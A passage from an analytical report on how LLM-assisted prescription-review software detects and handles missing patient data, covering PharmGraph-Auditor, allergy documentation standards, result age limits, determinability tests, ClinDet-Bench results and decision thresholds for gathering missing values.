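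LLMs fill the tables and the graph from drug documents, and their mistakes carry through to the gap reports. If the model fails to extract the creatinine criterion from the apixaban label, the system will never report a missing creatinine value. The developers tested this step against 3,874 facts that a senior pharmacist had extracted by hand from 100 documents. With GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-32B, the system found 85% to 86% of them. About 12% to 18% of what it extracted was wrong, and a wrong condition could make it report unneeded data as missing. A version built on newer models might do better, but someone would still need to check the extracted rules before a hospital relied on them.

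The review itself, which the developers call a chain of verification, has four stages:

1. **Planning.** The system divides the review into separate tasks, such as checking the dose or looking for allergies.
2. **Querying.** Ordinary code writes a database query for each task. It searches the tables for numerical limits and the graph for relationships. Because an LLM does not write the queries, it cannot invent a database field.
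3. **Selecting evidence.** One drug can have dozens of dosing rules for different diseases and patients. A selection tree compares them with the patient's details and keeps the most relevant one.
4. **Writing the report.** An LLM receives the prescription and the selected evidence. It links each finding to the source text and lists an information gap when the evidence depends on a patient fact that the record lacks.

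The developers give kidney function as an example of missing patient data. If the evidence includes an instruction to lower the dose in kidney impairment and the patient has no kidney result, the LLM should report the missing result rather than make up a verdict. Their longer case study concerns a dangerous interaction between two drugs, in a woman taking abemaciclib for breast cancer and rifampin for tuberculosis. It does not involve missing data, and her profile already indicates that her kidneys and liver are unimpaired.

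### How the selection tree could hide a gap

The third stage may undermine the fourth. The selection tree first looks for a rule that exactly matches the patient, for example one for age 65 and a creatinine clearance of 25. If there is none, it tries a broader rule, such as one for any kidney impairment. If that doesn't apply either, it uses the standard adult dose. It then passes a single rule to the LLM.

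This works well when the record is complete. A patient with normal kidneys doesn't match any rule for kidney impairment, so the standard dose is correct. But a patient with no kidney result doesn't match those rules either. If the tree treats the two patients alike, both get the standard dose.

This could happen with the 82-year-old woman on apixaban. Suppose the database has one row for the standard 5 mg dose and another for the reduced 2.5 mg dose with its three criteria. Without a creatinine result, the tree cannot establish that she meets two criteria, so it might select the first row. The LLM would then receive a prescription for 5 mg and a rule that specifies 5 mg. It would find no problem and no missing data, because it would not have received the row that mentions creatinine. If her creatinine were 1.8, she would be taking twice the recommended dose.

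The developers' description does not rule this out. They note that exact matches are often unavailable in real-world data, but they don't distinguish a patient whose value fits no rule from one whose value is missing. They also don't say whether the rule for any kidney impairment applies when kidney function is unknown. If it does, the LLM receives a rule that mentions the kidneys and can report that the information is missing, as in the developers' own example. Otherwise, the missing information may go unreported.

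Other parts of the system might still catch it. The standard-dose row could include a sentence about when to reduce the dose. The separate check for special populations could also retrieve a warning about kidney impairment. Either would depend on the drug and on how the LLM had divided up the label when it filled the database.

A similar loss can happen in the second stage. PharmGraph-Auditor uses SQL for its tables. In SQL, comparing a missing value with a number gives "unknown", and a query normally returns only the rows for which the comparison is true. If the patient's creatinine were missing, a query for rules that match it would therefore return no rules. The developers' sample query filters by drug name and then by conditions they do not show, so it is unclear whether this applies to their system.

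The simplest remedy would be to list the required data before choosing a rule. The software would retrieve every dosing rule for the drug and indication, list the patient facts that any rule uses, and compare the list with the record. It could then run the selection tree as before and pass the LLM both the chosen rule and the list of missing facts. The tree would also need three possible answers for each condition (met, not met and unknown) and should move to a broader rule only when the answer is "not met". This approach would flag some missing facts that do not affect the verdict, and a later step would have to filter them out.

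*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a related design for checking medical bills. Each billing code comes with its documentation requirements, which the LLM receives along with the rule. The LLM returns any requirements that are missing, and the final result can be "insufficient documentation". Billing is easier in one respect, because the code on the bill identifies the rule. In prescription review, choosing the right dosing rule may require a patient value that is missing.

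### Results on hospital records

The developers tested PharmGraph-Auditor on 100 real inpatient records and their prescriptions. They checked each record for indication, dose, contraindications, special populations and interactions, for a total of 500 audit points. A senior pharmacist with more than ten years' experience used the system's knowledge base to help identify 37 problems among them, which served as the correct answers.

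The table compares PharmGraph-Auditor with the hospital's existing rule-based software and with the same pharmacist working from memory. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of the 37 problems that were found. The numbers of flags and problems are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reviewer | Flags | Problems found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
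| Pharmacist from memory | 17 | 17 | 100% | 45.9% |
| Hospital's rule system | 48 | 25 | 52.1% | 67.6% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 35 | 26 | 74.3% | 70.3% |

PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the rule system, which is no real evidence that it detects more. With 37 problems, its recall of 70.3% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 83%. Its clearer advantage is that it raised 9 false alarms, compared with the rule system's 23. That difference accounts for almost all of its 13.4-point lead in F1 score.

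The results for special populations are more relevant to missing data. The rule system found none of the problems in this category, while PharmGraph-Auditor found most of them. The developers attribute this difference to facts such as kidney impairment and frailty often being in notes and laboratory reports, where the hospital's rules could not use them. If they are right, an LLM that reads the whole record can supply data that a rule system would treat as missing. But the rule system found almost as many problems overall, so it must have done at least as well in the other four categories combined.

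Indication was PharmGraph-Auditor's weakest category, with a precision of 0.46. Many of the false alarms concerned saline, which hospitals routinely use to dilute drugs and flush lines. Package inserts do not list those uses as indications, so the system flagged the saline as unjustified. With a naive gap report, doctors would likewise have to explain why a patient needs saline, even though ward staff already know the reason.

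The developers' reference answers probably favour their system. The pharmacist used material retrieved from PharmGraph-Auditor's own knowledge base, so a problem missing from it could count only if the pharmacist already knew of it. This would tend to raise the system's recall. It could also lower the rule system's precision, because a valid alert based on a fact missing from the knowledge base might count as false. The pharmacist's perfect precision when working from memory means little, because the same person decided which flags were correct. A fairer test would use several pharmacists with independent drug references.

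A more serious limitation for this topic is that the developers did not measure whether the reported information gaps were correct. They scored only whether the system found prescribing problems, and they do not report how many gaps it listed, how many were real or how many it missed. It is also unclear how they scored an audit point when the system reported a gap. Even a correctly reported gap could have reduced recall if they counted it as "no problem", or precision if they counted it as a flag.

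Inpatient records are also a fairly easy test of the gap reports. Hospitals routinely weigh patients and test their blood, so the data are more likely to exist. A community pharmacy that receives prescriptions without a weight, indication or kidney test result would be a much harder test.

### Giving a model the whole label

A much simpler design would give an LLM the patient's record and the complete drug label and ask it to review the prescription. The developers compared this design with their own on more than 1,000 artificial cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, created the cases by reading package inserts and writing prescriptions that violated them, and pharmacists checked a random sample.

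| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 79.2% | 95.0% | 86.4% | $0.0225 |
| LLM with the whole label | 57.6% | 76.5% | 65.6% | $0.0250 |
| LLM with no drug information | 39.3% | 52.3% | 44.9% | $0.0055 |

Giving the LLM the whole label worked much better than giving it no drug information, but PharmGraph-Auditor did better than both and cost slightly less than using the whole label because the LLM had less text to read. The developers attribute the difference to irrelevant material in long labels. That is plausible, but the cases also suited the system's design, because each error contradicted a statement in a package insert and the system is built to find the relevant statement. Its recall was 95.0% on these cases and 70.3% on the hospital records. Newer models are probably better at reading long documents, which could narrow the gap between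 PharmGraph-Auditor and using the whole label.

These cases tested whether a method could spot a deliberate error, so they provide no evidence about which method is better at reporting missing data. Using the whole label might help because it keeps the apixaban criteria together, including creatinine, whereas the selection tree might remove them. But Llama 3.1 405B identified that metformin and tenofovir called for kidney monitoring and still approved both without a kidney result. To compare the methods, researchers could take complete records, delete one value that the dosing rule needs, and count how often each method reports it missing.

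## Finding out whether the record holds the needed value

Once software has a list of the data that a check needs, it has to look for each item in the patient's record. An empty field does not always mean that the information is missing, and a filled field may hold a value that nobody should use. The main possibilities are these:

| State of the field | Example | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
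| Present and current | Creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL from last week | Run the check |
| Present but old | Creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL from three years ago | Apply an age limit, and show the old value with its date |
| Only in free text | A clinic note that reads "hives after amoxicillin" | Extract the fact and quote the note |
| Recorded as negative | "No known allergies" | Run the check with no allergies |
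| Asked but unknown | The patient remembers a reaction but not the drug | Report a gap, and mention that somebody has already asked |
| Never asked | A blank allergy field | Report a gap |
| Contradicted elsewhere | A listed penicillin allergy and a later test that found none | Show both entries |

### "No known allergies" and a blank field

Suppose a doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. A simple program checks the patient's allergy list and reports "no allergy conflict" if penicillin isn't on it. It gives the same result for a patient who told a nurse she had no allergies and for one nobody has asked. Once the program has stored "none" for both, later steps can't distinguish the two cases.

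Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, describe a patient in Madrid who went into anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction, after receiving amoxicillin. The patient had a history of hypersensitivity, but nobody had entered it in the electronic record, so no alert appeared. If the allergy field was blank, a message that the allergy status was unknown might have prompted someone to ask.

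Standards for health records distinguish a patient with no known allergies from one who hasn't been asked. In FHIR, HL7's main standard for exchanging records, *Resource AllergyIntolerance* recommends an explicit "No known allergy" entry for the first case and an empty list marked "notasked" for the second. The American version, HL7's *US Core AllergyIntolerance Profile*, instead puts a "Patient not asked" entry in the allergy list for the second case. A program that only counted entries would find one and might treat the patient's allergy status as known.

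Software also has to read each entry's verification status. If a patient with a "No known allergy" entry turns out to have an allergy, HL7 requires the old entry to carry the status "refuted". A program that ignored the status would find "No known allergy" for a patient who has an allergy.

Real systems follow these conventions to different degrees. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance* explains that in the company's hospital record system, an empty query response is the only sign that nobody has asked about allergies. GP Connect, the NHS specification for sharing general practice records, is safer. If a record has no allergy entries and no explicit "no known allergies", the system must return an empty list with the note "Information not available". GP Connect also requires the receiving system to block prescribing for a patient until someone has dealt with any allergies the system cannot fully interpret,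 which is much stricter than withholding a single check.

NICE's *Recording drug allergy status in electronic medical records*, official guidance for clinicians in England, allows three statuses: "drug allergy", "none known" and "unable to ascertain". None of them clearly describes a patient whom nobody has asked about allergies.

Medication lists have a similar problem. HL7's *ValueSet absent or unknown medications uv ips* has one code for having no information and another for "no known medications". The second can mean either that the patient takes no medications or that the known drugs were not relevant to that record, so an interaction check cannot safely rely on it.

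### Codes for why a value is missing

For other data, HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) provides a general set of FHIR codes that explain why a value is missing. They include the following, shown as they would apply to a kidney result.

| Code | Meaning for a kidney result |
|---|---|
| not-performed | Nobody did the test |
| temp-unknown | The result should arrive later |
| as-text | The result is in the text, not in the numerical field |
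| masked | Privacy or security rules hide the result |
| error | A fault in a system or process made the result unavailable |
| asked-unknown | Someone asked the source, who did not know |
| not-asked | The normal process never led anyone to ask |

These distinctions are useful because a pharmacist can wait for a pending result but has to request a test that nobody did. The codes help only if people or systems enter them accurately, and making a field compulsory does not ensure that.

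One American hospital found in 2017 that only 11.9% of its recorded allergies to beta-lactams (penicillins and related antibiotics) included the reaction. It then made the reaction field mandatory. *Beta-lactam comprehensive allergy management program in a community medical center* later reported that 49.1% of histories were complete and 50.9% listed the reaction as "unknown". The requirement probably helped a lot, but a program that only checked for empty fields would have counted every entry as complete.

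### How old a result can be

There is no agreed age at which a creatinine result becomes too old to use. The Dutch pharmacy project described earlier accepted kidney results from the past 56 weeks. Homan, Seeley and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of direct-acting oral anticoagulant (DOAC) prescribing*, counted results from the past 12 months in English general practice records. In a study of hospital patients, *Mind the data gap*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) treated any test more than 30 days old as missing. A result from 54 weeks ago would therefore be current under the Dutch rule but missing under the other two. The 12-month and 30-day limits were research definitions, not treatment advice.

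A single limit on how old a result can be is unlikely to suit every patient. A healthy adult's kidney function may change little in a year, but severe dehydration can make last week's result misleading. Software could use a shorter limit for hospital patients and treat results from before an acute illness as unreliable. Similarly, a year-old weight may be adequate for an adult but not for a growing child.

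Whatever the limit, the software should keep the old value and its date. If it discards them, the pharmacist sees only "no creatinine on record". The Dutch pharmacist who would accept an 18-month-old result well above the threshold needs both to make that judgment.

### How complete real records are

Homan and colleagues studied 430,778 adults in England who were taking a DOAC in February 2023. Creatinine was recorded for 94.3% of them, weight for 72.8% and creatinine clearance for 73.5%. The Dutch prescriptions described earlier came with far less information, but the groups are not closely comparable because the Dutch patients were starting a DOAC, while many of the English patients had taken one for some time. The English figures also cover only coded data, so some of the missing weights may be in doctors' notes.

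About a fifth of the English patients had a creatinine result but no creatinine clearance. Software can often fill this gap with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Creatinine clearance can be calculated from known values, but the result depends on which weight is used. Homan and colleagues point out that there is no national agreement on whether to use a patient's actual weight or the ideal weight for their height, and that general practice systems differ. Take an 80-year-old woman who weighs 75 kg, has an ideal weight of 55 kg and has a creatinine of 0.9. Her clearance is 59 using her actual weight and 43 using her ideal weight. In the dosing table that the researchers used, the daily dose of edoxaban, another DOAC, is 60 mg for a clearance above 50 and 30 mg for a clearance from 15 to 50. Software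 that calculates a clearance should therefore show which weight it used.

Studies that check records at the end of a hospital stay can overstate how complete they were when someone reviewed the prescription. In *Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting for Children and Young People*, staff under usual care entered a dosing weight for 72.0% of children at some point during the stay, but for only 49.3% before the first dose. When pharmacists helped write the medication charts, 83.3% of children had a dosing weight entered before the first dose.

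Some recorded weights are also plainly wrong. In a Canadian study of primary care records, *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance*, fewer than 10% of patients had no recorded weight, but women's weights ranged from 1.8 to 477 kg. In the Ugandan records in *From fragmentation to federation*, about half the patients had no weight, and the recorded weights averaged 132.8 kg. Software can reject an impossible weight and report it as missing, but it will not catch a plausible mistake, such as 58 typed for 85, which could change an apixaban dose.

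Information about why patients stopped a drug seems to be much rarer. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026) searched the case histories of people who had stopped buying a diabetes drug or a cholesterol drug. They found a reason linked to the drug for 436 of 4,928 patients who stopped the diabetes drug (9%) and 185 of 7,363 who stopped the cholesterol drug (2.5%). Their method missed some reasons, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. A pharmacist who sees a new prescription for a drug the patient once stopped will usually have to ask why they stopped it.

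### Where to look before reporting a gap

A sensible search starts with structured fields, which software can read quickly and exactly. It then moves to notes, then to linked records from other organizations, and ends with asking a person.

Searching the notes can find many values that are missing from structured fields. Lo, Varghese and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling Allergy Information in the Electronic Health Record After a Drug Challenge*, looked for the results of a sample of 200 drug challenge tests, in which a patient takes a drug under observation to see whether they react. A structured form gave the result for 42% of the tests. Adding a rule-based program that read the notes raised this to 76%.

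The program may also need linked records, because an allergy recorded in one system can be missing from another. Bakor and Ramírez studied 223 patients with a known drug allergy. The allergy was only in the hospital's system for 94 patients, only in the primary care system for 36, in both for 88 and only in free text for five. A program that read only the hospital's allergy list would have missed the allergy in 18% of these patients, compared with 44% if it read only the primary care list and 2% if it read both. Paper records can have the same problem. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* (Obeidat, Ud Din and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 88 patients that found the allergy status on 94.3% of nurses' drug charts but in only 25.0% of clinical notes.

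Software can reasonably stop searching for a creatinine result once it finds a current value. It should search every available source for allergies and current drugs, because one entry does not show that the list is complete. Of the 88 Madrid patients with an allergy recorded in both systems, 12 had entirely different allergies recorded in each.

A wider search will also turn up contradictions. Fourteen of the 200 allergy lists that Lo and colleagues checked did not match the patient's challenge test result. Thirteen still included an allergy that the test had not confirmed, and one omitted an allergy that the test had confirmed. The hospitals had more than 40 allergy specialists, so other hospitals may well do worse. The test result is usually better evidence than an old entry, but one patient with a negative test reacted when they took the drug again. Software should show the pharmacist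 both the allergy entry and the test result, with their dates, rather than silently choosing one.

The software should also keep track of which sources it searched. If the connection to the laboratory fails, "no kidney result found" is misleading, because the software could not check the laboratory's results. Sometimes only the patient can provide the missing information, as with the English woman whose insulin did not appear in her general practice record.

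### Reading a note without guessing

A note that reads "weight 71 kg at today's clinic" supplies a weight, but "slightly overweight" does not, although an LLM could easily turn it into a plausible number. A metformin prescription suggests diabetes but does not establish the diagnosis, because the drug has other uses. A reasonable rule is to accept a value only if the text states it or if it follows from stated values by a fixed calculation, such as a unit conversion. If the software needs any further assumption, it should report the value as missing and present the related text only as a clue.

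The Estonian study gave Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, clear instructions to return the passage about stopping the drug, a short version of the reason and the drug's name. Experts judged 93% to 98% of the passages and 95% to 96% of the reasons valid. The study's models did less well at working out whether the doctor or the patient had decided to stop, which takes more interpretation because notes often leave it unclear. Their F1 scores on this task were between 0.64 and 0.78, even though they could answer "unspecified".

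If a note mentioned a side effect and the patient had bought no more of the drug for a year, Šuvalov and colleagues also inferred that the side effect was the reason for stopping, even if the note did not mention stopping. This is sensible in research on thousands of patients. But a single patient might have stopped because of the cost, so a pharmacist reviewing one prescription should be able to see that the note mentions only a side effect.

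A quoted passage makes that possible. Lo and colleagues put a link to the clinical note next to each recommendation, so a doctor could open the two side by side. With an LLM, ordinary code can also confirm that the quoted words appear in the record, which would catch an invented quotation but not a real passage that the model had misread. Lo and colleagues' program made five errors in its 200 notes by picking up the results of earlier tests from long allergy histories. The quotation should therefore come with its date and enough surrounding text to show which test, drug or family member it concerns. Their program also gave no result when a note was too hard to interpret, which is better than giving a wrong one.

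### Telling a language model that a value is missing

When a developer turns a record into text for an LLM, empty fields often disappear. One remedy is to write "not measured" next to each missing test. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on ten models, including GPT-5, two gpt-oss models and several versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They gave each model the laboratory results of hospital patients and asked it to estimate the probability of a long stay, death in hospital or readmission within 30 days.

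The researchers compared four prompts. The first left out missing tests, the second listed them as not measured, the third left them out but told the model to consider why tests might be missing, and the fourth included both the list and the instruction. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual risk. If a model predicts a 30% risk of death for a group of patients and 20% of them die, the gap for that group is 10 percentage points.

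The results were inconsistent. gpt-oss-20b predicted long stays with better calibration under all three alternatives to leaving the tests out, but its predictions of death were worse. Qwen3 14B's calibration error rose by more than 50% when the prompt included the instruction. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to improve and smaller ones can get worse. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the estimated effects of model size was statistically significant. The instruction also tended to help larger models less than smaller ones on a separate measure, how well they ranked patients by risk.

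Predicting an outcome also differs from checking a prescription. Doctors order some tests only when they are worried, so a missing test can help predict an outcome by suggesting that the patient is fairly well, but a dose check needs the value itself.

One answer from gpt-oss-20b shows how the same reasoning could go wrong in prescription review. The patient had no recent INR, a clotting test used to monitor the anticoagulant warfarin. The answer included the claim that the missing result "suggests no anticoagulation therapy or bleeding risk". But people who take apixaban, another anticoagulant, do not need regular INR tests. If review software relied on that inference, it could miss a dangerous interaction between apixaban and a new drug.

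Labelling missing values is probably still worthwhile. Kobayashi and colleagues cite an experiment in which models were better at noticing deleted text when a placeholder marked the spot. For prescription review, the prompt should tell the model to treat a missing value as unknown rather than work out why it is missing. Developers would need to test the wording on their model and retest it whenever they change models.

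## Deciding whether a missing value could change the verdict

A check with missing data is determinable if its verdict is the same for every possible value of that data. Software tests this by working out the verdict for each possible value. If the verdicts all agree, it can give that verdict, and withholding it would be a needless abstention. Otherwise, it should withhold the verdict and report the missing data.

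### An unknown weight

Suppose an 80-year-old woman has a prescription for a drug that needs a lower dose when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Nobody has recorded her weight, but it is probably between 40 and 90 kg. For a woman of her age, the Cockcroft–Gault formula simplifies to:

clearance = 0.708 × weight in kg ÷ creatinine in mg/dL

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Clearance at 40 kg | Clearance at 90 kg | Verdict |
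|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47 | 106 | Full dose at any weight in the range |
| 1.2 | 24 | 53 | Depends on weight |
| 2.4 | 12 | 27 | Lower dose at any weight in the range |

At a creatinine of 1.2, the verdict changes at about 51 kg, so the software should report the missing weight. It could include the 51 kg figure, since a pharmacist who sees that the woman is much heavier doesn't need to weigh her. At a creatinine of 0.6 or 2.4, the software can give a verdict without her weight.

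Clearance rises steadily with weight, so the software only has to calculate it at the lowest and highest possible weights. This shortcut would fail for a drug that patients should avoid at both very low and very high clearance, because both weights could give the same verdict while a weight in between gave a different one.

The result also depends on the drug's cut-off. With a cut-off of 50 instead of 30, the check would need the woman's weight even at a creatinine of 0.6, because her clearance could be above or below 50. Software therefore has to repeat the test for each drug.

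The assumed range of weights also matters. Both verdicts hold for every weight from 40 to 90 kg, but the one for a creatinine of 2.4 is less secure. It would change if the woman weighed more than about 102 kg, as some 80-year-old women do. With a creatinine of 0.6, the verdict would change only if she weighed less than about 25 kg, which is hardly possible for an adult.

### Several missing values

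Many clinical rules add up points and compare the total with a threshold. *ClinDet-Bench* gives a simple test for these rules. The software calculates the minimum total by giving every missing item its lowest possible number of points, and the maximum by giving each its highest. The result is determinable if the minimum reaches the threshold or the maximum falls below it.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, illustrate this with CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over count for one point each, and a previous stroke or mini-stroke counts for two. A total of two or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the risk is high whatever the three missing items are. Another patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and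 the record lacks both age and stroke history. The total could be anywhere from one to four, so the risk is undeterminable. Counting missing items would wrongly suggest that the first patient's risk is harder to determine, because that record lacks three items and the second lacks only two.

The apixaban rule for atrial fibrillation works the same way, with one point for each of its three criteria and a threshold of two. It also shows why software has to vary missing values together. A 72-year-old with no weight or creatinine on record gets no point for age. If the software varies only one of the missing values and assumes the other is normal, the total never exceeds one. Checking the values separately would therefore miss that a patient with both a low weight and a high creatinine needs the lower dose. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) gives a similar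 example for a probability model, in which learning either of two facts alone leaves the most likely conclusion unchanged but learning both can reverse it.

However, the software may not need both values for the 72-year-old. It should request the weight first, because weight is usually easier to get and a weight above 60 kg would settle the dose without a blood test.

Some checks fail if any one of several problems is present, so a single known problem can settle them. If the record lists a severe penicillin allergy, the allergy check on amoxicillin fails even if the rest of the allergy history is missing. Passing the check requires much more information, because any unrecorded allergy could matter. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a fact that changes one condition in a rule from a fact that changes the final decision. The first kind may leave the decision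 unchanged because of the rule's other conditions. For example, a creatinine result could change the right dose of apixaban, but a patient who is actively bleeding shouldn't take the drug at any dose.

### How well language models do this

For *ClinDet-Bench*, a benchmark from February 2026, a physician wrote 94 short cases based on 16 clinical scoring systems. Of the cases, 32 were complete, 30 lacked some information but could still be decided, and 32 lacked information needed to decide them. For each case, eight models chose "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". The developers tested each model only on the scoring systems it had explained correctly beforehand, so ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain most errors.

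The developers used three prompts. The first asked only for an answer, and the second told the model to think step by step. The third added a dramatic warning about the consequences of mistakes and an instruction to choose "Unable to determine" when unsure. The table shows the share of correct answers for all eight models combined, calculated from the published results.

| Prompt | Complete cases | Determinable cases | Undeterminable cases |
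|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 98% | 89% | 44% |
| Step by step | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| Step by step with a warning | 99% | 86% | 64% |

The models made few mistakes when the information was complete. When it was incomplete, they were much more likely to give an unsupported verdict than to abstain needlessly. GPT-5.2 recognized only 11% of the undeterminable cases with the first prompt and 57% with each of the other prompts. Llama 4 Maverick recognized 86% with the warning, the highest rate, but it correctly judged only 62% of the determinable cases with that prompt.

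Among the 24 combinations of model and prompt, those with higher accuracy on undeterminable cases tended to have lower accuracy on determinable ones (rank correlation −0.45, p = 0.027). But Gemini 3 Pro got every determinable case right with all three prompts, while its accuracy on undeterminable cases rose from 43% to 67%. The developers' conclusion that reducing premature verdicts inevitably increases needless abstention is therefore too strong. The p-value was also calculated as if the 24 results were independent, although each model contributed three of them.

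With the step-by-step prompt, the models gave 125 wrong answers out of 666. A physician read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and found that in 102 the model had assumed a plausible value for missing information. In another 18, the model had treated the incompleteness itself as a reason to abstain or to choose the more serious category.

One of the 102 concerned a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis. The severity score had eight items, and three points or more counted as severe disease. Four items were normal and four were missing, so the total could be from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro correctly calculated that at least three of the missing results would have to be abnormal for the disease to count as severe. It then rated this unlikely because the known results were normal, and answered "Not met".

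GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition. The known items already gave the baby seven points, enough to count as normal, and the missing item could not lower the total. The model scored the known items correctly but answered "Unable to determine" because one item was missing.

Asking a model to check its own answers did not help. With the answer-only prompt, o3-pro marked all 32 of its answers on undeterminable cases as correct, but only 11 were.

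In October 2026, the same research group published results for some of the better models released since. Watanabe and colleagues gave five models pairs of incomplete cases and asked which case in each pair had enough information for a decision. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 34.2% of 120 pairs without reasoning, but on only 1.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Reasoning cut the error rate of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, from 42.5% to 12.5%. With reasoning, three open Qwen models had error rates between 10% and 20%. The prompt named the scoring system without listing its items, so some errors may come from recalling the rule incorrectly.

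The researchers then added one relevant fact to the undeterminable case in each pair, but still left it undeterminable. For example, they stated that the patient with high blood pressure, whose age and stroke history had been missing, was 68. This narrowed the possible total to between 1 and 3, which could still fall on either side of the threshold. Errors rose for every model, with and without reasoning. At the highest reasoning settings, the error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3% for Opus 4.5 and from 1.7% to 5.0% for GPT-5.5, though the GPT-5.5 increase was only four pairs.

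Adding irrelevant text instead, such as a family history of arthritis, had the opposite effect when the models did not use reasoning, making them less likely to pick the longer case as the one with enough information. The models' assessments of sufficiency therefore seem to depend partly on the amount of relevant information. In prescription review, a model might classify a record with a weight, a full list of diagnoses and twelve current drugs as complete even if the one creatinine result that determines the dose is missing.

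This finding also shows a weakness in ClinDet-Bench. The benchmark creates incomplete cases by removing more and more information from complete ones, so the undeterminable cases usually have the least. A model could have done fairly well just by abstaining whenever a case contained few relevant facts.

### What scoring systems can show about prescriptions

Scoring systems make good tests because a researcher can calculate the right answer. Some dosing rules, including the one for apixaban, have the same structure, so a model that fails on CHADS₂ may well fail on those rules too. The most common error in ClinDet-Bench is assuming that an unmentioned finding is normal. The same error would lead software to approve ibuprofen without a kidney result.

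But none of the 16 scoring systems was a dosing rule, and prescription review is harder. The prompts in ClinDet-Bench named the score and included an "Unable to determine" option, whereas a reviewer has to work out which rules apply to a prescription, and a drug label may contain dozens. Some conditions in those rules, such as "severe liver impairment", need clinical judgment, so two doctors may disagree about whether a patient meets them. A high score on the benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would do at prescription review than a low one.

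Prescription review can be easier if the developer has already turned a dosing rule into a structured form, because ordinary code can then calculate the minimum and maximum exactly. The model then doesn't have to judge whether a missing value could change the verdict, and can instead do what code does badly, such as finding a weight in a clinic note. It would still have to make that judgment for rules that exist only as prose.

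The strict definition works poorly for open-ended information, such as a patient's list of current drugs. The list might always be missing something, and the missing item could be any drug on the market. If software had to consider every possibility, it could pass an interaction check only when the list was known to be complete, so it would report a gap on almost every prescription. In practice, software has to ignore some possibilities.

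### When an unlikely value can be ignored

One way to decide is to estimate the same-decision probability, which *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes as the chance that a decision would stay the same after someone had collected more information. For a determinable check, it is 100%. If the 80-year-old's creatinine is 1.2 and 15% of women like her weigh less than 51 kg, the verdict "full dose" has a same-decision probability of 85%.

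Whether 85% is enough depends on how much harm a wrong dose would do and how hard it is to find out her weight. Pauker and Kassirer worked out how to balance these in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They considered a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient has a disease and can treat, withhold treatment or order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is very unlikely, treat without testing if it is very likely, and test only if the probability lies between two thresholds.

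The same reasoning applies to a missing weight. Let *p* be the probability that the woman's clearance is below 30, in which case she needs the lower dose. Let *a* be the harm if she needs the lower dose but gets the full one, and *b* the harm if she needs the full dose but gets the lower one. Without her weight, the expected harm is *p* × *a* for the full dose and (1 − *p*) × *b* for the lower dose. These harms are equal when *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). *The threshold model revisited* sets out the general version, which compares the expected value of treating and not treating a patient who may have the disease.

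Now suppose that getting her weight costs *c*, including staff time and any harm from the delay. An accurate weight removes the risk of choosing the wrong dose, so it is worth as much as the harm it would prevent. This is its value of information, which equals the smaller of *p* × *a* and (1 − *p*) × *b*. The pharmacist should get the weight if this value is greater than *c*. The two thresholds are therefore:

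- If *p* is below *c*/*a*, give the full dose without her weight.
- If *p* is above 1 − *c*/*b*, give the lower dose without her weight.
- If *p* is between the two, get her weight.

Suppose *a* is 100 units of harm, *b* is 40 and *c* is 2. The thresholds are then 2% and 95%, so a probability of 15% easily justifies finding out her weight. If getting the weight caused a long delay that raised *c* to 20, the thresholds would be 20% and 50%, and at 15% it would be better to give the full dose straight away.

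An unlikely value can still matter if the harm is large and the information is easy to get, so software shouldn't ignore a value based on its probability alone. Few patients have a severe penicillin allergy, but the reaction can kill and asking takes a minute, so software should report a blank allergy field before a patient gets amoxicillin. A weight of 25 kg is so improbable in an adult that no realistic harm would justify checking for it. At a creatinine of 2.4, the possibility that the woman weighs more than 102 kg is harder to dismiss, since at that weight she might get too little of a drug she needs.

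Gemini 3 Pro's answer about the man with pancreatitis considered only how likely three abnormal results were. Even if they were unlikely, overlooking severe pancreatitis could be very dangerous, and a hospital could easily do the missing blood tests.

The calculation assumes that the new information is accurate. A patient's own estimate of her weight may be wrong, which would make it less useful. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how to adjust the two thresholds for a test that sometimes gives the wrong answer. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* describes the opposite error, in which treating a test with a range of possible results as simply positive or negative leads to too little testing. Software could make a similar mistake if it checked only whether clearance was above or below 30, because a result of 12 might rule out a drug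 altogether, while a result of 29 might require only a lower dose.

Finding realistic numbers is the hardest part. A hospital could estimate the distribution of weights from its own records, but patients with no recorded weight may differ from the rest. The harms are even harder to estimate. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers have tried several ways of measuring doctors' treatment thresholds without agreeing on the best one. Developers will probably have to work with pharmacists to choose rough limits, such as the age limit of 70 in the Dutch kidney project.

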